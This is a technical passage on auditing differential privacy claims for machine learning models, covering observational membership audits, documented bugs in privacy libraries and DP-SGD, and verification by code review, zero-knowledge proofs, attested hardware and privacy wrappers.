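An outsider who arrives after training can't randomly choose which records went into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) likens an audit under these conditions to an observational study, and an audit with random selection to a randomised medical trial. The auditor collects some records known to be in the training data and some known to be outside it, and looks for a difference in the model's behaviour on the two groups.

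Known members are often easier to find than non-members, since Wikipedia pages from before the training date are likely in most language models' training data. The ideal non-members are a random part of the data that the developer held out of training and published. Without that, the auditor can use text written after the training date, or have another model generate text that resembles the members.

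Differences between members and non-members can mislead the auditor even if the model leaks nothing. Suppose the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023. Anyone can tell many of them apart by vocabulary and subject. An auditor who counted those correct guesses as leakage would reject a privacy claim even for a program that ignores its data.

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues therefore estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its contents alone. They train a classifier on members and non-members without giving it any output from the audited model, then correct the audit in one of two ways.

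- **A global correction.** If every propensity lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the contents alone are worth at most an ε of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The auditor runs an ordinary one-run audit and subtracts 1.39 from the result.
- **A correction for each record.** The auditor randomly discards guesses that the contents made easy. In the version for trade-off functions, a guess on a record with propensity 0.5 always stays, one with propensity 0.8 stays with probability 1/4, and one with propensity 0.99 stays with probability 1/99.

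The global correction adjusts every record by the amount required for the one whose propensity is furthest from one half, so it quickly uses up the evidence. Correcting each record separately preserves more evidence, as long as many records have propensities near one half.

They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The members were 64-token passages from its training data, and the non-members were passages generated by another GPT-2 model. Six classifiers estimated the propensities. The table lists the resulting lower bounds on μ.

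| Passes through the training data | No correction | Corrected, range over six classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 to 0.76 |

The corrected bound rises as the model overfits. Because the passages stay the same, this rise is good evidence of memorisation. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, the uncorrected value after 150 passes converts to an ε of about 9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the corrected values to about 2.8 to 3.2. Without the correction, an auditor would have wrongly rejected a claim of ε = 8.

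For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the corrected μ was about 0.6 when all the weights were trained from scratch and below 0.1 when only the last linear layer was trained. In a simulation with a true μ of 2/3, the uncorrected audit's result exceeded the true value once the two groups differed enough, but the corrected audits' results never did.

### When there is no good comparison group

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues prove that if members and non-members have nothing in common, no correction can make an audit possible. For example, other researchers had compared Enron emails, which are in the training data of the Pythia language models, with emails from a spam collection. A classifier that never saw the language model could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly, and after the correction, the lower bound on μ was zero.

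Synthetic non-members can fail in the same way. Images from a well-known generator looked realistic but contained traces that every classifier the researchers tried could detect. Even official test sets can have this problem. In a collection of wildlife photographs, classifiers could distinguish the training images from a test set intended to match them, and correcting for the difference left only 14% of the effective sample.

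The opposite error occurs when non-members are too similar to members. The wildlife collection includes consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the comparison group, a model that memorised the first may respond to both as if they were training data, so the audit detects little leakage. A dishonest developer could cause this deliberately by training on the records the auditor plans to use as non-members. The auditor can avoid that risk by using text written after training, but such text differs more from the training data.

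The guarantee is also weaker than in the coin-flipping game. Steinke and colleagues' bound holds for any finite number of canaries because the auditor knows that each coin was fair. Here the auditor has to estimate the propensities, and the bound is valid only if they are correct or conservative. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues allow for sampling error by refitting the classifier 600 times on resampled data, which is justified only for large samples and under conditions that nobody can check. They recommend publishing the classifier and the records so that critics can try to build a better one, and a developer accused of a false claim would have a strong incentive to do so. If a critic's classifier separates the groups more sharply than the published one allows, the audit fails.

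### Language models behind an API

The sample size in this kind of audit is the number of records tested, and API calls serve only to measure each record's score. It therefore doesn't matter that repeated calls don't produce new samples of the training program's output. The GPT-2 audit scored passages by perplexity, which summarises the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. A customer without the weights can compute perplexity only if the service reports probabilities for text that the customer supplies.

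If the service returns only generated text, the customer has to keep calling it until the model produces the passage. A continuation with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million calls. Without finer scores, the customer can detect only strong memorisation, and would guess "in" when the model completes a passage and otherwise abstain. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues expect attacks on restricted services to reveal too little to give a useful bound, particularly when the developer did train with differential privacy.

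Random identifiers offer a better comparison group than ordinary text. Some researchers use cryptographic hashes that already occur in training data, because anyone can generate new random strings with the same distribution. The real and generated hashes differ only in whether the model was trained on them, so there is no distribution shift to correct.

An auditor of VaultGemma could take documents known to be in the training corpus, each containing a different hash, and create a fake alternative to each hash. The auditor would then use the probabilities the model assigns to guess which hash in each pair is real. Exchanging one sequence for another doubles ε from the claimed 2 to 4, so under the claim each guess could be right up to 98.2% of the time. The auditor would need 166 correct guesses in a row to refute the claim at 95% confidence. If the true privacy curve is Gaussian with μ = 0.33,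 no auditor could be right more than about 63% of the time. The calculation assumes that each hash occurs in only one training sequence.

Outsiders who publish on the web can create their own canaries. Liu and Xiong describe a technique for proving that a model used someone's data, in which the owner makes two slightly different versions of a dataset, releases one, and later tests which version the model has learned. A website owner could flip a coin to choose which version of each page to publish, guess the choices from the trained model, and then apply Steinke and colleagues' bound. If the developer's crawler skips some pages, the owner's guesses get worse but the bound stays valid. The owner would have to publish before the developer collects the data, and each page would have to end up in a single training record and not affect whether the developer keeps the other pages. If VaultGemma's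 mixture repeated each page seven times, the guarantee for exchanging all the copies of a page would be so weak that even guessing every page correctly would not contradict it.

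## What audits have caught and what passing one shows

Audits have refuted several real claims of differential privacy. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the open-source code of a new private training method, whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21 on MNIST. They trained 100,000 models with a canary and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged about 4.9% of the models trained with the canary and 0.17% of the others. This gave an audited ε of 2.79, 13 times the claim, at 99.99999999% confidence. The code had underestimated how much one record could change an update, so it added too little noise. Because the claim was so strong and the error so large, 500 models per side would probably have been enough to refute it at 95% confidence.

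### Shuffled batches

Other audits have caught programs that shuffle their data but report the ε calculated for independent sampling. Shuffling uses every record exactly once in each pass, which gives an attacker more information.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audited DP-SGD with shuffling, including two common shortcuts. In partial shuffling, the program shuffles only part of the data at a time. In batch-then-shuffle, it splits the data into batches and shuffles only their order. All the audited values were far above the claimed ones.

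| Claimed ε | Audited ε, partial shuffling | Audited ε, batch-then-shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

Batch-then-shuffle is risky because a record can share a batch with the same other records throughout training. If those records have distinctive gradients, an attacker can tell which steps used that batch. Abadi and colleagues proved an ε of 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for independent sampling. With the same settings and δ, ε is 13.2 against an attacker who can identify the 100 steps that used the record's batch.

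An audit that isn't designed to find this fault can easily miss it. Modi and colleagues audited shuffling and independent sampling on MNIST at a nominal ε of 10, with 400 models each and a blank image as the canary. Using the direct formula and separate models to choose the threshold, they got audited values of 0 to 0.37 for shuffling and 0.07 to 0.67 for independent sampling, so the program that shuffled looked more private even though it lacked a valid proof.

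### Checking a program from the inside

Programming errors are often easier to find in a program's intermediate values than in its outputs. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source privacy libraries this way. Their method relies on the rule that private data should influence a program's behaviour only through the functions that add noise.

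1. Run the program on a small dataset. Record the input and output of every noise-adding function, and its declared sensitivity (the most that one record is supposed to change the input).
2. Run the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but make each noise-adding function return the output recorded in step 1.
3. Compare the two runs. Any difference outside the noise-adding functions means that private data has leaked into the rest of the program. The inputs to these functions may differ, but only by the declared sensitivity.

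In one of their examples, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the inputs to the noise function are 6 and 8. They differ by 2 instead of 1, so the true ε is twice the claimed one. An auditor who sees these inputs can find the error in two runs. If the claimed ε were 1, an auditor who saw only the noisy counts would need about 100 runs on each dataset to refute it.

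The method assumes that the noise functions are correct. If the auditor doesn't trust one of them, a slower version of the test runs that function many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss from the samples.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues found faults in eight of the libraries.

| Library | Component | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | logistic regression | clips the data, then computes a covariance from the unclipped copy |
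| SmartNoise SQL | privacy accountant | omits a logarithm, so it reports a higher ε than necessary |
| Diffprivlib | linear regression | calculates the noise from a feature's lower bound only, which can result in no noise |
| Diffprivlib | logistic regression | takes the list of classes from the private data |
| Private-PGM | JAM, a synthetic data method | underestimates the sensitivity of a score |
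| Synthcity | PrivBayes, a synthetic data method | adds no noise at one setting, and chooses its next step from a private value |
| MOSTLY AI | synthetic data engine | spends the privacy budget twice but counts it once, and chooses steps from raw data |
| dpmm | PrivBayes and AIM, synthetic data methods | takes the range of each column from the private data |
| Opacus | DP-SGD | calculates the batch size from the number of private records |

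They report 13 privacy violations in their abstract, but their summary table lists 12 faults, and the one in SmartNoise SQL only makes the accounting too cautious. They found nothing wrong in JAX-Privacy, PipelineDP, or the parts of OpenDP and Google's library that they tested. In a separate test, seven of ten implementations mishandled infinite values and "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results. Any comparison with "not a number" comes out false, so it can pass through a check meant to clip it.

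This kind of audit requires the source code and control of the program's random numbers. A clean result covers only the dataset pairs and program paths the auditor tried. Cebere, Erb and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a failure that occurs in 0.01% of runs.

### A division missing from the proof

The fault in Opacus, Meta's library for private training, also affects the usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* points out that the usual analysis covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but the program then divides this sum by a batch size. Dividing by a fixed number would be harmless post-processing, but the expected batch size is qn, the sampling rate times the number of records, and n changes when neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record. Some programs divide by the number of records actually drawn, which also depends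 on the private data.

Dividing by a larger number shrinks the noise, so if one dataset has four records and its neighbour has five, the noise for the larger one is 4/5 as strong. The program draws separate noise for every weight, so an attacker who can subtract the gradients can estimate the noise level from many draws. If the model has 100 weights, σ is 10 and every step uses every record, this attacker can use a single update to tell the datasets apart with an error rate of about 6%. Under the usual analysis, the error rate should be at least 48%.

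*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* tested the update rules of four published training methods, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. The tests used single updates on datasets of four and five records, with 10,000 trials per setting. Three of the methods were rebuilt on an older version of Opacus to match the published descriptions.

The audit was too slow to run on large datasets, so the evidence for those is theoretical. For datasets of 60,000 images, the corrected guarantee was still noticeably weaker than the claimed one for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, but it stayed close to the claim for the method that divides by the actual batch size. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that a program leaks more, because the new analysis may be too pessimistic.

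A rough calculation suggests the leak is real for large models. With d weights and n records, the change in the noise level alone gives a μ of about √(2d)/n per step. For one of the tested models, with about 1.5 million weights and 60,000 records, μ is about 0.029 per step. The gradients of 60,000 records can occupy at most 60,000 of the 1.5 million dimensions, and the attacker can read the noise level from the rest. Over 10,000 steps, μ grows to about 2.9 for an attacker who sees every update. With q = 0.005 and σ = 10, the usual accounting gives a total of about 0.05.

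Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. Most neighbouring datasets then have the same divisor, and the usual guarantee holds for them. But a worst-case guarantee also has to cover the pairs where the divisor changes, which happens once in every 200 dataset sizes when q = 0.005. For example, adding the 60,000th record raises the divisor from 299 to 300. This changes the noise level by about one part in 300, compared with one part in 60,000 without rounding.

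Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance or treating the dataset's size as public. Under the replacement definition, both datasets have the same size, so the expected batch size does not change. VaultGemma's guarantee compares a dataset with a copy in which one sequence is blanked out, which also leaves the expected batch size unchanged.

Earlier audits had found no violation in DP-SGD, even when they measured almost all of the claimed ε. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* explains that those audits tested the noisy sum but not the division that follows it.

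### How large a fault can pass

Passing an audit is stronger evidence when the audit can recover more of the true ε. An audit that recovers a share s contradicts a claimed ε of 8 only when the true ε is above 8/s. That threshold is 9.5 at 84%, the share that Agrawal and colleagues reported for their one-run audit, and 12.7 at 63%. An ε of 12.7 lets the probabilities of an output under neighbouring datasets differ by a factor about 110 times larger than an ε of 8 does.

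Auditors usually measure this share on a correctly built program, using a canary chosen for that program. If a fault doesn't affect that canary, the audit may detect none of the extra leakage. The direct formula also has a ceiling, so an audit with 500 models per side would pass any program with a claimed ε of 5 or more, even one that adds no noise.

Suppose one program in ten has a serious fault and correct programs almost always pass. If the audit catches half of the faulty programs, about 5.3% of those that pass are still faulty. If it catches only one in twenty, the figure is 9.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass. An auditor with the code, but not one with only the finished model, can estimate the detection rate by breaking copies of the program, for example by halving the noise, and auditing those.

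### A program that hides from canaries

Modi and colleagues built a version of DP-SGD that has the same proved ε as the standard one, but existing audits of it return values near zero. After each pass through the data, this version scores the training records, normally by the largest coordinate of each record's gradient. It then drops the highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, it dropped five records per class after each of 100 passes, a total of 8 to 10% of the training data.

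The privacy proof still works because each score depends only on the record and the current model, which is already private. Records shared by two neighbouring datasets therefore get the same scores in both. If the program drops the k highest-scoring records from each dataset, the remaining datasets still differ by at most one record, so training can continue as if it had started from neighbouring datasets. For example, if k is 1 and the scores are 9, 7 and 4 in one dataset and 7 and 4 in the other, the program leaves 7 and 4 in the first and 4 in the second. A filter that compared each record with the average gradient would break this argument, because one record could change all the scores. The published pseudocode divides by the expected batch size, so the guarantee holds only if the dataset's size is public.

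The table gives audited values at a claimed ε of 10.

| Canary | Data | Ordinary DP-SGD | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Canary designed by Jagielski and colleagues | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Canary designed by Jagielski and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

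These values come from audits that each used 400 models and the statistical methods most favourable to the attacker. The contrast is much smaller when the audit uses the direct formula and chooses the threshold on separate models. With those methods, ordinary DP-SGD never exceeds 0.67 either for blank images and similar simple canaries.

The filter reduced accuracy only slightly in most experiments. On MNIST, test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. But auditors choose canaries because they are unusual, and the filter removes unusual records. In a test with coloured digits, where 0.5% of the images in each class had the less common colour, it removed all of those images. A model's overall accuracy can therefore stay high while its accuracy for small groups falls.

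Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered program is more private than the theory predicts, or auditors need stronger tests to measure what it leaks. They tried to design a canary that would evade the filter. Adjusting the canary image delayed its removal from about the sixth pass to the seventeenth, but no version survived all 100 passes. The best version gave an audited ε of 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it.

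Other defences have looked strong until someone changed the attack. HAMP, for example, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that ignores confidence and checks only whether the model correctly labels shifted and mirrored copies of an image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries that HAMP was supposed to protect. The same attack detected only 0.95% when they used their filter, even without DP-SGD's noise.

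Modi and colleagues did break the filter by inserting gradients directly into training. They inserted 500 gradients pointing one way and 600 weaker ones pointing the opposite way, so that the two groups cancelled. The filter removed the 500 and exposed the rest, which raised the audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26. This value measures leakage from a group, so it doesn't contradict a claimed ε of 10 for a single record. The attacker must also know the filter's settings, and Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs.

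The definition of differential privacy gives another reason to doubt that the filter lowers the true ε much, at least against an attacker who sees every update. The guarantee is worst-case, so it has to cover a dataset in which more than 500 records in the canary's class always score higher than the canary. Because the filter drops at most 500 records per class over 100 passes, the canary would stay in training throughout, and the program would treat it just as ordinary DP-SGD does.

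An audit on such a dataset could help decide between the two explanations. If it found an ε near 10, the earlier audits had missed the leakage. To show that the filter improves privacy, someone would have to prove a smaller ε, perhaps only for attackers who see the final model and can add only ordinary records. A low audited ε is weaker evidence when the developer benefits from it, because a developer can adjust a program until the known audits find nothing, whether or not the program leaks less.

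## Evidence that goes beyond black-box queries

To get stronger evidence than attacks can provide, an auditor needs something besides the model's outputs. This could be a description of the mechanism, its source code, a record of the training run, or a proof that the run followed the stated training procedure.

### Testing a mechanism against its description

Gilbert and McMillan consider an auditor who receives an untrusted description of the mechanism that lists the probability of every output on every dataset. The auditor must reject any mechanism that is α-far from private, even if the description is false. They are required to accept only when the mechanism is private and the description is exactly right, so they may reject a private mechanism that the developer described wrongly.

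For approximate differential privacy, their tester (Proposition 16) has three steps.

1. Calculate δ from the described probabilities at the claimed ε. If it is above the claimed δ, reject without running anything.
2. Run the mechanism on D and test whether the outputs fit the description for D. Do the same for D′.
3. Accept if both sets of outputs fit.

This works because, by Lemma 11, a small error in the described distributions changes δ by at most (1 + e^ε) times that error.

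Checking a developer's description of a mechanism takes fewer runs than estimating its output distribution. Suppose a developer states that a mechanism picks uniformly from the same million outputs on every dataset, which would be perfectly private, but it actually picks uniformly from one half of them on D and from the other half on D′. In 3,000 runs on D, the stated mechanism would produce an average of 4.5 pairs of runs with the same output, and the actual one would produce 9. An auditor who rejects the description at seven or more pairs would reject a true description 17% of the time and accept this false one 21% of the time. Estimating the distribution to within 0.25 would take about 2.5 million runs, because the auditor would have to see most of the outputs.

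A description also helps with the mechanisms behind the N^(2/3) bound, in which fairly common outputs repeat so often that they hide the rare ones. The auditor can use the description to identify which outputs should be common and leave them out of the count.

In general, checking takes on the order of √N/α² runs, compared with N/α² for estimating. Proposition 16 gives the proximity parameter as α, but its proof yields (1 + e^ε)α. Correcting for this multiplies the number of runs by (1 + e^ε)², which is about 14 at ε = 1. With N = 1,000, ε = 1 and a proximity parameter of 0.02, the corrected formula gives about 1.1 million runs, up to a constant factor. The tester without a description needed 340 million.

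### Pure privacy with a description

A description also makes pure differential privacy testable if the rarest output on any dataset has a probability, p_min, above zero. If the description gives every output a probability of at least p_min, the auditor knows how many runs should produce each output and can reject if one appears too rarely.

Gilbert and McMillan prove in Theorem 17 that on the order of ln N/(α²p_min²) runs are enough. Their tester checks that each output's observed frequency is within a factor of e^α of its described probability, and that no ratio between the two datasets is too large. The theorem gives the proximity parameter as 10α, but the factors in the printed proof multiply to 12α.

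Theorem 18 gives a lower bound of order 1/(p_min·α²) on the number of runs. Its printed example has the same fault as the one in Theorem 12, but an example with two outputs, ψ and ω, fixes it. In the description, ψ has probability p_min on D and e^ε·p_min on D′, and ω has the remaining probability. This is private as long as p_min is at most 1/(1 + e^ε). The actual mechanism outputs ψ on D with probability e^(−α)·p_min, which raises the true ε by α. Detecting that small shortfall takes about 0.74/(p_min·α²) runs.

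With 100 outputs, p_min = 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.1, the lower bound is about 740,000 runs, while the formula in Theorem 17 gives 46 billion. Most of this gap arises because the proof uses an inequality that treats rare outputs as if they varied as much as common ones. The Chernoff bound accounts for their rarity and reduces the sufficient number of runs to the order of ln N/(p_min·α²), or a few million here.

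### Why a description does not help with model weights

For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, √N is 2^(8 billion), a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The requirement for pure privacy is even larger, because 1/p_min is at least N, which has about 4.8 billion digits.

The developer could not supply the description anyway, since nobody can compute these probabilities for a neural network. The developer could instead describe the distribution of a single score, such as the model's error on a canary, grouped into 20 ranges. That would make N small, but the factor of 1/α² would remain, and the test would check only that score.

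Gilbert and McMillan note that a developer willing to publish a full description might as well publish the source code, although companies often consider their code proprietary.

### Reading the proof and the code

The proof for DP-SGD covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, which no amount of sampling can do. An auditor with the code can check whether the program meets the assumptions of the proof. The size of the model hardly affects how much work this check takes, because the claimed ε depends on the sampling rate, noise level and number of steps, not the number of weights.

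Software can do part of this work. Gilbert and McMillan list tools, including type systems, that use formal logic to verify privacy from source code. A type system for privacy can track how much each value in a program can change when one record changes. Such a tool would reject the program described earlier, which doubled a count but added noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. It doesn't need test data because it analyzes the code itself.

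Code review can still miss mistakes, as the faults in widely used privacy libraries show. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic and a perfect random number generator, which real computers do not have. Even a flawless review covers only the code the auditor received, and the developer could have trained the released model with different code.

### Checking clipping, noise and sampling step by step

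An auditor can connect the code to a particular model by checking the training run. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) suggests verifying that the trainer clipped each example's gradient and added noise at every training step. For this check, the developer could let the auditor see each step's batch, individual gradients and noisy sum.

Clipping is the easiest part to check, because the auditor can recompute every gradient and measure its length. To check the noise, the auditor subtracts the sum of the clipped gradients from the noisy sum. With a million weights, this leaves a million random numbers, enough to measure their standard deviation to within about 0.07% in a single step. The auditor also has to compare the noise across steps. If the program reused the same noise at every step, each step would look correct on its own, but an attacker could cancel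 the noise by subtracting one update from another.

Batch sizes can also show how the records were sampled. With 60,000 records and a sampling rate of 0.005, independent sampling produces batches of 300 records on average, with a standard deviation of 17. A program that shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches puts exactly 300 records in each one.

These tests cannot show that the noise was truly random. A developer could generate it from an encrypted copy of Alice's record, like the encrypted bits in the earlier example. The auditor therefore has to influence the random numbers. In a standard method, the developer commits to a secret random string and the auditor sends another. The program generates its noise from both strings, so neither side can choose the result. The auditor must not learn the developer's string, because the auditor could then compute the noise and subtract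 it.

Checking every step takes about as much computation as training, so an auditor could check a random sample instead. If 1% of the steps are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a single step without noise can break a strong guarantee. In VaultGemma's run, a sequence had a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of being in any given batch. One noiseless step would reveal the sequence with roughly that probability to an attacker who sees every update, and that probability is about 370,000 times the claimed δ. An auditor who checked 299 of the 100,000 steps at random would miss the noiseless step 99.7% of the time.

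*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* points out that tight guarantees usually depend on conditions that are hard to verify, such as training on small batches. The privacy proof for sampling requires the choice of records to be random and hidden from the attacker. In Abadi and colleagues' example, where ε was 1.26, an auditor who could confirm only that each record was used in at most 100 steps could certify an ε of 13.2. An auditor who could confirm nothing about sampling would have to assume that every record was used in every step, which gives an ε above 400.

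The paper looks for an approach that takes less computation in convex problems, where the error has no local minima above its lowest level. Suppose the trainer minimises the average error plus a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² on the weights w, and no example's gradient is longer than L. Replacing one of n records then moves the best weights by at most 2L/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 60,000, that is 0.0033. Checking can also be easier than training in these problems. An auditor can test whether the trainer found the best weights by computing the gradient once over the whole dataset, without knowing the training steps, because the gradient is nearly zero only close to the minimum. This check is not available for language models because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

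### Proving private training without revealing the data

Step-by-step checks require the developer to show the auditor the training data, but cryptography can remove this requirement. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the data and the starting weights. The string reveals nothing about them, but it will no longer match if the developer later changes either one. The developer then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the hidden values is true without revealing anything else.

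Checking such a proof can take less computation than redoing the work it covers. For example, multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product AB = C, the auditor can pick a random vector x and test whether A(Bx) equals Cx, which takes three million multiplications. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass if the entries of x come from a large enough range.

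*zkDL* (2023) applies zero-knowledge proofs to ordinary training. The trainer commits to the training examples, their labels and the starting weights, then proves that the training steps followed from them. The paper proves that the protocol leaks nothing about the data or the model, by showing that someone who knew only that the training was done correctly could simulate everything the auditor sees. Ordinary training adds no noise, so the trainer's proof provides no evidence of differential privacy.

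An earlier system, VerDP, combined zero-knowledge proofs with differential privacy for database queries. As *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains, VerDP ensures that a query is differentially private and then proves that the answer is correct for the hidden data. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to DP-SGD in a system called Confidential-DPproof. After training, an auditor can verify, without seeing the model or the data, that the developer trained the model on a private dataset with the promised guarantee. *PAC to the Future* builds proofs for PAC privacy, which is a different definition from differential privacy.

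A proof of training, unlike an attack, gives the auditor an upper bound on ε and evidence that the run satisfied the assumptions behind that bound. This is enough to certify a differential privacy claim, provided the auditor trusts the inputs.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover the gradient of every example in every batch, as well as the clipping and the noise. According to *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024), the circuit (the list of elementary operations to be proved) is so large that Confidential-DPproof relies on an interactive protocol, in which the developer and the auditor exchange a great deal of data. An interactive proof normally convinces only the auditor who takes part. Other outsiders would have to trust that auditor, since the developer and the auditor could have made up the transcript together.

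The proof also depends on the data being genuine. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports that Confidential-DPproof is vulnerable to data forging attacks because the developer, not the auditor, chooses the training data. A developer could train an ordinary model on people's medical records, use it to generate an artificial dataset that repeats many of those records, and then run DP-SGD on that dataset. The proof would be valid, but the guarantee would cover the artificial records instead of the patients. Starting weights that already contain the private data would cause the same problem.

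Duplicates are a more ordinary problem. A guarantee for single records weakens with every extra copy of a record, as it does for VaultGemma, and the auditor cannot see the committed data to count the copies. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* suggests verifying that trusted parties independent of the developer produced the training data. That may be possible for hospital records, but it is hard to see how it would work for text collected from the web.

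### Attested hardware

Google's keyboard system gets its data from independent parties, since each phone encrypts its own records before Google receives them. The system relies on trusted execution environments, areas of a server that the processor isolates from the server's owner. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software running inside, a process called attestation. Daly and colleagues use AMD and Intel processors with this feature.

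1. A phone receives an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in protected hardware. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy, which names the programs allowed to use the data.
2. The phone encrypts its data and ties it to that policy.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected hardware that is running the software named in the policy.
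4. The program trains the model inside the protected hardware. The operator sees only the results that the program releases, such as noisy versions of the model.

The policy contains the full text of the training program, so anyone can read the program in the public log and check how it adds noise. Outsiders can also rebuild the surrounding software from its source code and compare the result with the logged fingerprint. In Google's previous system, phone owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they could not verify what the servers did.

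The program can also enforce a privacy limit. An example policy in the paper sets a maximum zCDP of 0.58, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The program may load other settings while it runs, and these do not appear in the log, so an auditor has to read the code to confirm that no setting could weaken the guarantee.

Daly and colleagues do not count any privacy gain from random sampling, because the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. The guarantee depends on limiting how often each phone takes part and on spacing its rounds far apart. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, each phone took part at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds in between. Under the old system, each phone took part at most eight times, with at least 561 rounds in between.

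The protection does not seem to have slowed training. The English model that Google tested on live users took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the previous one, mainly because the new system does not have to wait for phones to be available. A Japanese model used data from 17.8 million phones, twice as many as before. However, the largest model so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, and the experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

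An outsider who relies on this evidence has to trust the chip makers, the phone software that performs the checks, and the isolation of the protected hardware. The isolation is incomplete. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), all at Google, found that an insider at the data centre could learn about people's data from indirect signals that the privacy proof does not cover, such as the length of encrypted messages. They developed defences against two such signals but describe several others as open problems.

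The guarantee covers one device, so someone who types on two phones gets less protection. For the English model, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from 2.7 for one phone to about 6.0 for two.

### Wrappers that add the noise themselves

Another option is to leave the developer's program unverified and put a trusted layer between it and the public. Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues study such layers, called privacy wrappers, in *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025). The holder of a dataset x receives a program f from an analyst and wants to publish f(x), the program's answer on x. The wrapper runs f on x and on subsets of x, then returns either an approximate answer or no answer. Its output is differentially private for every f, including malicious ones.

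Suppose f returns 1,000 if Alice's record is in the data and 0 otherwise. Publishing the answer would reveal whether she is there, even with a little noise added. The wrapper also runs f on subsets without Alice, finds that the answer changes abruptly, and does not release an accurate answer. If f instead computes an average over 1,000 people, removing any 14 of them changes it by at most 1.4% of the gap between the highest and lowest values, so the wrapper can return a useful answer.

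In one version, the analyst states a limit c on how much a single record can change the answer. If c is correct for the dataset x and its large subsets, the wrapper adds Laplace noise with a scale of order c/ε, which is the best possible even for a known function. If the analyst lies, the answer may be useless but is still private. Another version works out the sensitivity itself, for functions with a finite range of answers.

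The wrapper's main drawback is the number of times it has to run f. It may need to examine every subset made by removing up to λ records, where λ is of order (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors, λ is about 14, and a dataset of 1,000 records has about 10³¹ such subsets. Linder and colleagues prove that no wrapper with comparable accuracy can use significantly fewer runs, even if it also examines other datasets.

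A wrapper of this kind returns a single number, so it could not release a trained model. Even publishing one number about a model, such as its accuracy, would require a new training run for each subset. PATE, the private prediction system described earlier, uses the same principle with a manageable amount of computation. Its guarantee holds no matter how the provider trains the teachers, and training 250 teachers takes only 250 runs, each on a small part of the data.

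With a wrapper, outsiders no longer need to trust the author of f, but they do need to trust whoever holds the data and runs the wrapper. If the developer is also the data holder, outsiders still have to verify that the wrapper ran, for example through attested hardware.

### Tying API answers to one model

The methods above concern how a developer produced a model, but a customer with only API access also has to establish which model is answering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, and that an attacker could alter the reply. The customer can't reliably detect either from the output alone.

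*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a provider can solve this problem. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, such as a cryptographic hash, and sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. The customer can check the proof without learning the parameters.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes earlier zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The table lists the resources required, as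 reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Speed of proving | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
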